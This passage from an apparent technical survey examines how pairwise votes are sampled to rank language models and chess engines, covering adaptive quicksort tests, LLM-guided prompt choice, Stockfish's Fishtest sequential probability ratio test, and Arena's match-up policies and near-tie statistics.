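The percentages also depend on how many votes each record holds. On LMArena, 9.7% is about 9,100 votes, which implies a record of about 94,000 votes, or 91 per pair. UltraFeedback has about 475 per pair, so a test that stops after 90 votes uses nearly all of a pair's votes on LMArena and about a fifth of them on UltraFeedback.

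The adaptive version varies the error it permits in each comparison. After a pilot of 20 votes, it sets the tolerance for a pair to

α = min(cap, 1 / (G(ξΔ + ζ)))

where G is the estimated evidence per vote and Δ the estimated difference between the two models' win rates. The multipliers ξ and ζ keep the total error within a budget. Close pairs give little evidence per vote, so they get a looser tolerance, and a mistake on them also does the least harm to agreement.

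Ordering the models in two pairs, one 100 Elo points apart and the other 50, takes about 365 votes to leading order with 5% error on each pair. Allowing 2% error on the wider pair and 8% on the closer one keeps the total error at 10% and takes about 345 votes, so dividing the same total error unevenly saves little in this case. Allowing more total error can save many more votes.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues separated these two effects by running quicksort with one constant tolerance equal to the adaptive version's average. On LMArena, with chosen prompts throughout, the share of votes was 15.0% at a 5% tolerance, 11.1% at the matched constant tolerance and 9.7% with the adaptive one, so most of the saving came from permitting more errors. On UltraFeedback the shares were 11.5%, 11.9% and 6.8%, in the same order, so the uneven allocation produced all of the saving. The cap in these experiments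 was 99%, so the algorithm could settle the closest pairs with almost no protection against error.

These tests leave out a natural baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit to a random sample of the same size. With 9,100 votes, each of the 46 models appears about 400 times, which gives its rating a standard error of about 17 Elo points. The average agreement of 62.6% implies a typical gap between models of about 90 points. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, errors of 17 points swap only models with close ratings and reduce agreement by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points that Quicksort lost.

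The difference is plausible because each of quicksort's tests uses only the votes between its own two models, while a rating fit also uses their results against every other model. In addition, a model that loses to the pivot by bad luck stays in the wrong part of the pool permanently. So the 9.7% shows that most of the recorded votes were unnecessary for a good ranking, but not how many votes adaptive sampling saves over uniform sampling.

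SERPANT, the e-process method of Gu and colleagues, has a stricter guarantee and so needs more votes to order a pair. Given the same number of votes, it could order none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6% of those on PPE and 36.6% on UltraFeedback. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran it with the votes divided among all unresolved pairs, which gave each pair about nine votes on LMArena. With a 5% error rate shared among all 2,070 ordered pairs, SERPANT must reach a wealth of 41,400 to order a pair, but nine straight wins can raise its wealth from 1 to at most 512.

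The PPE record contained too little data to judge rankings closely. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues searched every possible order of its top ten models for the one with the highest agreement. The sorted ranking's correlation with that order (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was only 0.51, compared with 0.91 on LMArena. But the votes on 23 of the 45 PPE pairs were consistent with an even match, and these pairs accounted for nine of the sorted ranking's ten wrong decisions.

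### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Some prompts separate two models better than others. If both models answer a simple question perfectly, votes between them are nearly random, while on a hard programming task one model may win nine votes in ten. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore choose both the pair of models and the prompt for each vote.

Suppose two prompts are equally common and model A wins 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so its overall win rate is 75%. The best sampling plan draws the prompts in proportion to 3^0.9 and 3^0.6, or 58% and 42% of the time, where 3 is A's overall odds of winning (75 to 25). To keep the test fair, the algorithm multiplies the wealth after each vote by the prompt's true share divided by its sampling share, which is 0.86 for the first prompt and 1.20 for the second. The evidence per vote rises from 0.131 to 0.144, so the test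 needs about 9% fewer votes. Choosing prompts doesn't reduce the number of votes if A's win rate is the same on every prompt.

In practice the algorithm has to predict these win rates. Before each vote, a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reads the opening of every remaining prompt and the results of ten earlier ones. It picks the ten prompts most likely to separate the two models and predicts a win rate for each. Poor predictions mean the test needs more votes, but its error guarantee still holds.

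Choosing prompts this way gave a modest gain on individual pairs, taking fewer votes than random prompts for 57% of the pairs on LMArena and PPE and 59% on UltraFeedback, where 50% would mean no difference. In full rankings with a 5% error per comparison, the share of the votes that quicksort used fell from 15.6% to 15.0% on LMArena but rose from 28.4% to 29.7% on PPE. The gain was consistent only with adaptive tolerances, when quicksort needed 28% fewer votes on LMArena, 20% fewer on PPE and 43% fewer on UltraFeedback. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that good predictions matter more when a test ends after few votes.

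A method called Active Testing, which picks the prompts with the least predictable outcome, beat random prompts on only 12% of the LMArena pairs. Uncertain prompts help estimate a model's performance accurately, but the votes on them split almost evenly, so they provide little evidence about which model is better.

Ranking the LMArena models took about 9,100 calls to Gemini, which cost about $70 in total. Choosing prompts with Gemini instead of at random saved about 3,200 human votes, so the calls cost roughly 2 cents per vote saved. On UltraFeedback, where each call included about 43,000 tokens of text, they cost 10 cents per vote saved. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, chose prompts about as well as Gemini.

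### Finding the best arena model at the lowest cost

Finding a single winner leaves more room for savings than ranking every model. Gharat and colleagues tested their cost-aware algorithm on Chatbot Arena win rates for four tasks: generating images, writing text, answering questions about images, and searching the web. They kept only models with public prices, which left eight image generators and five text models. All four pools have a Condorcet winner. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task with a permitted error of δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

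The table gives the average total query cost. Image and text prices are in different units, so the costs are comparable only within a column.

| Algorithm | Image generation | Text | Vision | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the best plan, using prices | 2,823 | 21.5 | 77.0 | 1,015 |
| Tracks the best plan, ignoring prices | 2,931 | 22.8 | 78.9 | 1,079 |
| Spends equally on every pair | over 10 times as much | 73.8 | 364 | over 10 times as much |
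| Uses prices, stops on confidence intervals | 1,461 | 12.8 | 42.6 | 973 |

The algorithm that samples every pair equally uses the same stopping rule as the two above it, so any difference in the number of comparisons they need comes from how they choose match-ups. Adaptive sampling reduced that number by a factor of 3.4 for text, 4.7 for vision, and more than 10 for the other two tasks.

In the image-generation data, the best generator beats the others 60% to 74% of the time, while the next four are almost even with one another. Only seven of the 28 pairs involve the best generator, and comparing the other 21 does little to rule out its closest rivals. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the optimal sampling plan needs about 3,700 comparisons to leading order, while uniform sampling needs about 29,000. A pool with two nearly equal leaders would need far more comparisons under any plan.

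Using prices reduced the cost by 2.4% to 5.9%. The 99.7% confidence intervals of the two tracking algorithms overlap on all four tasks, but these intervals extend three standard errors on each side. For text and search, the difference in cost is 2.5 to 3 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. For vision, it is only about one standard error.

The saving is small because games against a cheaper opponent rarely provide enough evidence to justify the switch. For example, the sixth-best image generator loses to the best one 68% of the time and to the second-best 60% of the time. A game against the best generator therefore provides 3.3 times as much evidence, so playing the second-best instead saves money only if each game costs less than 30% as much.

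A better stopping rule made a larger difference. Replacing the likelihood-ratio test with confidence intervals reduced the number of comparisons by 40% to 48% on three tasks and by 4% on search. The figure for image generation is uncertain, at 1,461 ± 907.

The tiny δ of 10⁻¹⁰ favours the tracking algorithms. With 28 pairs, their forced exploration amounts to rotating evenly through the pairs for nearly 800 comparisons, which is a small part of the run at this δ. It would be a much larger part at δ = 5%, where the best plan for the image generators needs only about 280 comparisons to leading order.

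### A bandit with a language model as judge

A bandit can also request new comparisons as it runs, which is affordable when a language model does the judging. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find the best instruction prompt for a language model. Double Thompson Sampling chooses which two prompts to compare. Llama 3.3 70B then answers the same question under each prompt, and a judge, by default the same model, picks the better answer. The system shuffles the order of the two answers because judges can favour one position.

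One test used four categories of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real web-search queries. The pool had 50 prompts, which form 1,225 pairs. Wu and colleagues give the number of comparisons per round as 50 in one place and 25 in another, so the 15 rounds included either 750 or 375 comparisons, fewer than one per pair. After each round, a model scored the leading prompt's answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. The table shows the average score over the four categories.

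| Method for choosing match-ups | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Self-Sparring | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| RMED | 4.27 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| RUCB | 4.24 | 4.32 | 4.34 |
| MergeRUCB | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.34 |
| Uniform sampling | 4.21 | 4.28 | 4.31 |

Double Thompson Sampling needed five rounds to reach the score that uniform sampling reached in 15, which is about a third of the judge calls. With the same number of judge calls, it scored about 0.1 points higher on the five-point scale. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

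RUCB and MergeRUCB both have regret guarantees, but on average they were barely better than uniform sampling, and in one of the four categories they were worse at every stage. Double Thompson Sampling and Self-Sparring both choose entrants by random draws from their estimated strengths. Wu and colleagues suggest that this suits short, noisy runs, because methods based on confidence bounds use too many of their limited comparisons trying to separate near-ties. This fits the earlier example with three entrants, where Double Thompson Sampling concentrated on the likely winner long before RUCB did.

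The quality of the judge mattered more than these differences. Wu and colleagues measured it on reasoning tasks with known answers, using inputs on which two prompts led to different answers. On a geometric shapes task, Llama 3.3 picked the better answer 59% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked it 87% of the time. By the measure from the second section, a comparison judged by Llama 3.3 provides about one-nineteenth as much evidence as one judged by Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

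They also ran Double Thompson Sampling on 20 fixed prompts with a perfect judge, which always prefers the more accurate prompt, and it found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama 3.3 as judge, the prompt leading on the geometry task stayed between sixth and eighth in actual accuracy. A bandit finds the prompt the judge prefers, so if the judge's errors are systematic, more comparisons increase confidence in the wrong prompt.

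One remedy is to give unreliable votes less weight. When two prompts lead to the same answer, the judge has to compare the reasoning, which is a noisier signal. Wu and colleagues tried recording such a win as 0.7 for the winner and 0.3 for the loser, instead of 1 and 0. With this change, the leader usually improved more steadily, and performance hardly dropped on tasks where the judge was already consistent.

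Llama 3.3 also gave the final scores, so the system might have found prompts whose answers only Llama rates highly. Wu and colleagues compared ten of its prompts with ten from a rival method that also uses a judge, and had models from other families score the same answers. The rival method's prompts scored lower with all of these models, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. In a small check with 20 examples, ten human raters agreed with Llama's choice 87% of the time on average.

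### The cost of waiting for results

Adaptive sampling needs earlier results to choose the next match-up, so it is harder to run in parallel than uniform sampling. In the LMArena test, each vote can happen only after the previous vote is in, Gemini has chosen a prompt and two models have answered it. If a vote takes one minute from start to finish, a hundred annotators working on randomly chosen match-ups would collect 9,100 votes in about an hour and a half, while adaptive sampling, run one vote at a time, would take more than six days.

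The choice of sorting algorithm affects how much of this work can run in parallel. Merge sort sorts small groups first and then merges them. It can merge different groups at the same time, but the comparisons within a merge have to run one after another. For 46 models, up to 86 of the 213 comparisons have to run in sequence. At about 43 votes each, that is 3,700 votes, or two and a half days. Quicksort is easier to run in parallel because comparisons with the same pivot do not depend on one another, so 45 can start at once. The two methods used almost the same number of votes on LMArena.

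Votes for one pair can also arrive in batches. An e-process stays valid if the evaluator fixes the bet before each batch and checks the wealth only afterwards. Because the winner may be clear partway through a batch, a test with batches of 20 would collect about ten unnecessary votes on average, which adds roughly a quarter to a 43-vote comparison.

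## How working rating systems choose their match-ups

Two public systems have documented procedures for running comparisons. Fishtest, where the developers of the chess program Stockfish test changes to their code, compares one pair of versions at a time and ends each test as early as it can. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, chooses among many pairs of language models and collects votes indefinitely.

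### Fishtest's stopping rule

Fishtest plays a changed version of Stockfish against the current version on volunteers' computers. As Stockfish explains to new contributors, a central server collects the results and ends each test once they are statistically significant. The opponent is always the current version, so Fishtest can save games only by stopping early. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which measures how much better one of two hypotheses explains the results so far:

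1. Fix two possible values for the gain from the change. For a change meant to strengthen the program, the first test uses a gain of 0 and a gain of 2 on a scale called normalized Elo.
2. Play games in pairs that start from the same opening, with the programs swapping colours.
3. As results arrive, calculate how many times as likely they are under a gain of 2 as under a gain of 0, and take the logarithm.
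4. Pass the change if the logarithm reaches 2.94, reject it if the logarithm falls to −2.94, and otherwise play on.

The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, and it gives an error rate of 5% in each direction. Runs that end at the upper limit are about 19 times as likely under a gain of 2 as under a gain of 0. So if the test passes 95% of changes worth 2, it passes about 95% ÷ 19, or 5%, of changes worth nothing. The lower limit works the same way in reverse.

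The likelihood ratio behaves like the gambler's wealth in an e-process, so checking it often does not raise the error rate. The lower limit lets Fishtest stop and reject a change that doesn't help, whereas an algorithm that must name the better of two entrants may never stop if they are exactly equal.

The hypotheses specify only the gain, not how often games are drawn, so Fishtest uses a generalized version of the test. It replaces the unknown quantities with their maximum-likelihood estimates under each hypothesis, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*.

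### A worked test

Normalized Elo measures a program's lead relative to the noise in its results. If the average score per game is s and its standard deviation is σ, the lead is

x = 347.4 × (s − ½) / σ

For small leads this equals ordinary Elo when every game is an independent win or loss, because σ is then ½. Draws and paired games make σ smaller, so the same ordinary lead counts for more. For hypotheses b₀ and b₁, the logarithm in step 3 is close to

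n × (b₁ − b₀) × (x − (b₀ + b₁)/2) / 347.4²

after n games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces the results for a change to how Stockfish prunes its search. It passed the first test after 89,472 games, or 44,736 pairs:

| Points won by the changed version in a pair of games | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 317 | 10,389 | 22,942 | 10,757 | 331 |

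The changed version won 396 more games than it lost, for a score of 50.22% and a lead of 1.5 ordinary Elo points. The σ estimated from the pairs is 0.258 per game, so the normalized lead is 2.986. The formula gives 89,472 × 2 × (2.986 − 1) / 347.4², or 2.94, which matches the value Fishtest reported.

Counting by pairs nearly halved the length of this test. If an opening favours White, each program tends to win with White and lose with Black, so the pair ends level. Treating the same games as independent would give a σ of 0.359, which would nearly double both the variance and the number of games needed to detect the same lead.

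### How many games a test takes

Stockfish approximates a running test as a random walk between the two limits. The same approximation gives the chance of passing and the average length of the first test. The second column converts the gains using the σ from the worked example.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Ordinary Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | 0.01% | 59,000 |
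| 0 | 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 99.7% | 88,000 |
| 5 | 2.6 | over 99.9% | 44,000 |

A fixed-length test would need about 327,000 games for the same two error rates. The sequential test takes half as many on average when the true gain is 0 or 2, and far fewer when it is well outside that range. The test is slowest when the true gain is 1, halfway between the hypotheses, because the results then fit both equally well.

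Individual tests vary widely around these averages. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025) lists a change for multi-threaded play that passed after 14,992 games. Its raw score implies a gain of about 6 ordinary Elo points, but raw scores tend to overstate the gain when a test passes this early, because luck usually contributes to the early pass. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) includes a test that failed only after 376,800 games, in which the changed version scored 49.91%.

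In the second section, distinguishing two entrants 1.5 points apart took roughly 300,000 games at δ = 5%, if every game was a win or a loss. Fishtest needs 88,000 games on average for the same gap, mostly because draws and paired openings reduce the variance per game to about a quarter of a coin flip's.

### Two tests in a row

In the first test, each program has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes moves to a second test with six times as much thinking time, which compares the hypotheses that the change gains 0.5 or 2.5 normalized points. A worthless change passes the second test about 1.2% of the time and passes both about once in 1,700 attempts. The faster first test filters out most bad ideas before they reach the slow games. A change worth 2 normalized points at both speeds passes both tests 77% of the time.

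Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early. The tests can detect small gains. According to the guide, a change that makes the program 1% faster passes 85% of the time.

Tests of code simplifications use different hypotheses, a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25. A change with no effect on strength passes each of these tests about 90% of the time, compared with 5% under the first standard test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260213-0615* (2026) records a simplification that passed at the longer time control after 233,772 games, with 59,502 wins and 59,499 losses.

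The changed version can also be stronger at one speed and not at another. In November 2025, the developers retuned Stockfish's search for a new neural network. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025), the retuned version failed the short test after 108,320 games and passed the long one after 43,272. The developers accepted it, reasoning that its benefit grew with thinking time. An algorithm that searched for the best version using only short games would have rejected it.

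### Choosing the bounds

The number of games the test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the two hypotheses. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends bounds of 0 and 10 for most chess programs, because weaker programs still have larger improvements to find. With those bounds, rejecting a change that adds no strength takes about 6,400 games instead of 160,000.

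Tight bounds waste games when the gap turns out to be large. A developer of the chess program Komodo matched it against itself at two search depths, using Stockfish's older bounds of −1.5 and 4.5. The test stopped after 273 games, of which the deeper search had won 149, lost 30 and drawn 94, a lead of about 160 Elo points. Thirty games would normally be enough to detect that. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements. Evidence builds up slowly when bounds suited to a 1-point gap are used on a 160-point gap, as it does with a fixed stake in the betting tests described earlier.

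The Stockfish project reports that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which is equivalent to about 30 changes that each add 1.5 points.

Fishtest also tunes numerical settings, using a stochastic approximation method that resembles Yue and Joachims' search-engine algorithm. It plays two games between a version with slightly raised settings and one with slightly lowered settings, then moves the settings a small step towards the winner's. The difference between the versions and the size of the step both shrink during the run. The method uses only head-to-head results, but it does not identify a winner with a stated error probability, so the developers still have to put the tuned version through the usual tests.

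### Arena's move from running Elo to a refit

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform chooses the pair and changes its sampling weights as models join and leave.

When Arena launched in 2023, it updated Elo ratings after each vote, and the ratings varied considerably. Its operators tried to tune K so that ratings were stable but new models could still rise quickly. They then averaged the results over 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes, which gave stable ratings but confidence intervals that were too wide. In December 2023 they switched to a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the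 announcement by the research group that ran the site, gives two reasons for the switch: Arena holds the complete record of votes in one place, and most models do not change.

The ratings hardly changed, because the average of many shuffled Elo runs was already close to the fitted ratings. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which became wider for new models with few votes, as they should be. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that running scores never converge to the true strengths, whereas a fit to all the data does if such strengths exist.

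For the refit, LMSYS stopped combining votes for different versions of a commercial model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. LMSYS could not tell whether visitors really preferred the March version. The voters might have changed over the summer, and the March version had been removed from the site before several newer models were added. LMSYS put it back and compared the two versions directly.

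### Correcting for an uneven schedule

Arena shows some pairs more often than others, and in the first section's table of X, Y and Z the schedule alone could decide which entrant had the highest fitted rating. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by weighting each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability that the platform chose that pair. The fitted ratings then approximate those from an even schedule.

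Suppose the platform pairs X with Y in 94% of match-ups and shows each of the other two pairs in 3%. An unweighted fit ranks X first. With weights, one vote between X and Z counts 31 times as much as one between X and Y, and Y returns to first place.

Weighting makes the ratings noisier. After 1,000 votes, X and Z have met about 30 times, so their observed win rate has a margin of error of ±18 percentage points. The weighted fit gives that rate the same influence as the rate between X and Y, which has a margin of ±3 points. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the unweighted fit would estimate the same ratings with less noise. Weighting also can't remove the effect of copies in the pool.

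### The 2024 rule for choosing pairs

Chiang and colleagues choose each pair at random, with a probability proportional to the reduction in uncertainty that one more vote would bring:

P(a) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes for pair a so far and v is the variance of a vote. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after another vote. The rule therefore aims to make each pair's win rate more precise, which improves the ratings only indirectly.

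In one example, models A and B have split 400 votes evenly, while C has won 90 of its 100 votes against D. For simplicity, v is the ordinary variance of a win-or-loss vote, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win.

| Pair | Votes | v | Standard error now | Reduction from one more vote | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 400 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.000031 | 17% |
| C and D | 100 | 0.09 | 0.0300 | 0.000149 | 83% |

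The rule shows C and D almost five times as often as A and B, although C already leads D by 13 standard errors. A dueling bandit looking for the best model would drop D and use its votes to compare A and B, if those two were among the leaders.

The reduction is approximately √v / (2n^1.5), so it shrinks quickly as a pair collects votes. In the long run, a pair's vote count is proportional to v^0.2. An even pair gets only about 23% more votes than a 90–10 pair, so sampling is close to uniform.

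The published definition of v is flawed because it depends on the order in which a pair's models are listed, though that order carries no information. It takes the variance of the votes after reweighting, counting a win for the second-listed model as 1 and a win for the first as 0. If the platform shows a pair 10% of the time and one model wins 90% of the votes, v is 8.19 when the stronger model is listed second and 0.99 when it is listed first. Followed literally, the rule would choose the pair nearly three times as often in the first case.

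Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 213,576 votes, simulated new votes from those ratings, and compared their rule with random pairing:

| Goal | Votes with random pairing | Votes with the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Ratings to a precision of 0.3 (52 Elo points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

A model's rating already combines its results against every opponent, so running more comparisons on poorly measured pairs does little to improve it. Leaderboards report ratings, so the 5% saving is the relevant one.

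In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) instead choose match-ups for their effect on ratings. They measure how much is known about a model's rating by adding up p(1 − p) over its votes, where p is the model's fitted chance of winning. A vote against an equal opponent adds 0.25 and a vote in a 90–10 pairing adds 0.09, so the even match-up gives almost three times as much information. Their method reduced uncertainty about a chosen model's rating with fewer added votes than sampling in the style of Arena's 2024 rule.

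### Arena's current policy

Arena's published policies have since moved to simpler weights. An earlier version, from when the site was called LMArena, gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after release. The ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3, to give visitors a better experience. With these weights, a single newcomer in a pool of 100 models would reach 3,000 votes after about 38,000 votes in total, compared with 150,000 under uniform sampling.

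The policy of April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes sampling of public models "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra votes for new or leading models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers the site's agent mode, keeps the adjustments but no longer gives these examples. Both versions set the same limits on pairing:

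- Every battle includes at least one publicly available model.
- At least 20% of battles are between public models only.
- Arena may retire a model, for example when a newer one in the same series replaces it.

Up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model that a developer is testing privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the uneven sampling that results from private testing and extra weights.

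Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a margin of error of about ±22 Elo points, which places a newcomer only roughly.

The first limit on pairing affects a developer who wants to release the better of two unreleased versions. The two versions can never meet on Arena, so the developer has to compare their results against public models. With 1,000 votes for each version, the difference between their ratings has a standard error of about 16 Elo points. If all 2,000 votes were between the two versions, it would be about 8. The indirect comparison needs four times as many votes to reach the same precision.

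### How these rules differ from a dueling bandit

Arena has to rate every listed model, whereas a dueling bandit would stop sampling most of them. In a pool of 100 models with similar strengths, where the best two are 5 Elo points apart, uniform sampling under the Bradley–Terry model takes about 2.9 million votes, to leading order, to separate those two at δ = 5%, compared with 29,000 if every vote went to that pair. Arena has enough traffic to make uniform sampling workable. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* puts Arena's total at 82 million votes by June 2026, up from about 240,000 in January 2024, although these include votes on models that Arena has since retired.

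Visitors also use Arena as a free chatbot, so a match-up between two weak models gives them worse answers. Extra weight for leading models makes such match-ups rarer, much as a bandit that minimises regret would. But the weights follow fixed rules based on a model's age or rank, not on how uncertain it is which model is best. Under the old policy, a model in eleventh place would have got no extra votes after its first 3,000, even if its confidence interval overlapped the leader's.

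Arena's search also has no end, because new models keep being added. Its vote minimum determines when a rating appears on the leaderboard, and voting continues afterwards. Each Fishtest run ends with known error rates, but it only tests whether one change beats the current version. The current version, including the change if it was accepted, then plays the next challenger, much as Interleaved Filter keeps its current best option until a challenger beats it. Rejected changes never play one another, so the process improves a single program without ranking the alternatives.

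No live public rating system appears to use a dueling bandit to find its top player or model. Companies could use one privately to choose between their own models, where they control the match-ups and need to find only the best one.

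## What recorded votes show about the top of a leaderboard

An algorithm can find the best entrant only if the pool has one and its lead is large enough to detect. Researchers can check both conditions using recorded votes that compare AI models. Small pools usually contain a model that beats all the others, but the top models in large pools are often too close to tell apart with the votes available.

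### Cycles and Condorcet winners

Gharat and colleagues looked for cycles and Condorcet winners in seven sets of votes. Four come from the Chatbot Arena tasks on which they tested their algorithm. The other three are an early release of Chatbot Arena conversations and two collections of votes on generated images and videos.

| Votes | Condorcet winner | Do the models have a complete order? |
|---|---|---|
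| Arena, image generation | An unnamed model, A | No |
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes |
| Arena, vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | No |
| Arena, search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | Yes |
| Early Chatbot Arena conversations | GPT-4 | No |
| Video generation | Stable Video Diffusion | No |
| Image generation, second collection | Playground v2.5 | Yes |

Only one standard dueling-bandit assumption, the existence of a Condorcet winner, held in all seven. Strong transitivity, which Interleaved Filter and the pivot algorithms rely on, failed in all of them. In the arena's image data, for instance, A beats D 63% of the time and D usually beats C, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

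The vision votes contain a cycle in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three, so the cycle lies below the top and doesn't stop an algorithm from finding the Condorcet winner.

Some of these cycles may be due to chance. In the arena's image data, B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% and C beats B 51%. Confirming a 52% win rate takes about 3,700 votes at δ = 5%. If four models were exactly equal, each observed majority would be a coin flip, and the results would contain at least one cycle 62.5% of the time.

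Chance can also produce a Condorcet winner. Among five equal models, one will appear to beat all the others 31% of the time, and among eight, this happens 6% of the time. Gharat and colleagues treat observed win rates as true ones, and in the last three datasets they required only one vote per pair. Their four arena pools also leave out models without public prices, and an omitted model might have beaten the winner. The image data are more convincing, because A beats each of its seven rivals at least 60% of the time.

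Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues graphed which model won the majority of votes in each pair in larger pools, and found many cyclic groups among the 46 LMArena models and the 19 in PPE. Within such a group, a chain of wins leads from any model to any other, so no ranking of the group agrees with every majority. The graph for UltraFeedback's 17 models was much closer to a linear order.

These graphs make people's preferences look more cyclic than they are. Even if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the observed majorities among three models 20 Elo points apart would form a cycle about 14% of the time with 91 votes per pair, the average in the LMArena record. A pool of 46 models contains many such trios.

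Cycles also reduce a single ranking's agreement with the votes only slightly. A Bradley–Terry ranking agrees with nearly as many votes as picking the majority's favourite separately in every pair. The gap is 1.1 percentage points on LMArena, 1.0 on PPE and 0.2 on UltraFeedback, and cycles, real or accidental, can account for no more than that. HodgeRank, which allows for cyclic preferences when it fits its scores, did no better than Bradley–Terry.

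If the leaders beat each other in a cycle, there would be no Condorcet winner. An Elo fit or the Borda criterion would usually still give a leader, but some rival might beat it head to head.

In six of the seven datasets, Gharat and colleagues found a pair in which the usual winner did not have the higher average win rate. In the arena's image data, C beats B 51% of the time, but B has the higher average win rate, 53.7% to C's 52.9%. Model A leads under all three definitions there, with an average of 66%, so the choice of definition affects only the order of the runners-up.

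### Near-ties

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates how many votes a comparison needs if the number is fixed in advance. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the answer is about

n = 2.63 / Δ²

where Δ is the better model's win rate minus one half, and ties don't count. This follows the inverse-square law of the second section, with a constant about 1.75 times as large because a fixed-length test cannot stop early.

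Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median pair would have needed only 26 votes, because the better model won 82% of the time. But in six pairs the better model won no more than 60% of the time. The median margin among those six was 7.2 percentage points, which requires about 506 votes. On another platform, BigCodeArena, 41% of comparisons between coding models were this close.

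Most of the 34 pairs are easier to separate than the current leaders. When two models are 5 Elo points apart, the stronger one wins 50.7% of the time, and the formula gives about 51,000 votes to tell them apart. With 91 votes per pair, as in the LMArena record, direct votes can reliably detect only gaps of about 120 points or more. A rating fit does better but still needs many votes to separate near-ties.

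Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before a full study. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives a sample size of 731 votes. But that result is compatible with a true win rate from 42% to 70%, so the study might need fewer than 70 votes, or the other model might be better. A pilot of this size can show that a gap is large, but it gives little information about the size of a small one.

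Sometimes no number of votes is enough. If the votes share a common influence, such as an unusual group of visitors, each new vote partly repeats the earlier ones. Lee measures this with a correlation ρ between votes. To match n₀ independent votes, a study then needs

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

The formula gives no valid answer once n₀ reaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.001, even unlimited votes carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, so the study could never reliably detect a gap below about 36 Elo points. Lee found almost no correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt, but prompts rarely repeat there, and the check would not detect an influence shared by all votes.

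Choosing prompts more cleverly may not help either. Lee proves that when all prompt types are about equally informative, no way of dividing votes among them beats sampling in proportion to their frequency by more than a constant factor. If a few types carry most of the information, a study can gain by screening all of them briefly and then concentrating on the most informative. This fits the modest savings Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues got from choosing prompts for individual pairs.

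Lee also argues that carefully selected prompts make differences between models easier to see, citing MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, where win rates varied less from prompt to prompt than on Arena. But in Lee's figures, the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 percentage points) than on Arena (32.1).

A study that fails to find a difference has not shown that two models are equal. It may only have had too few votes.

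### Voters and tasks that differ

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) judged 200 comparisons again by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If votes split evenly between two answers, this means two judges agree 60% of the time.

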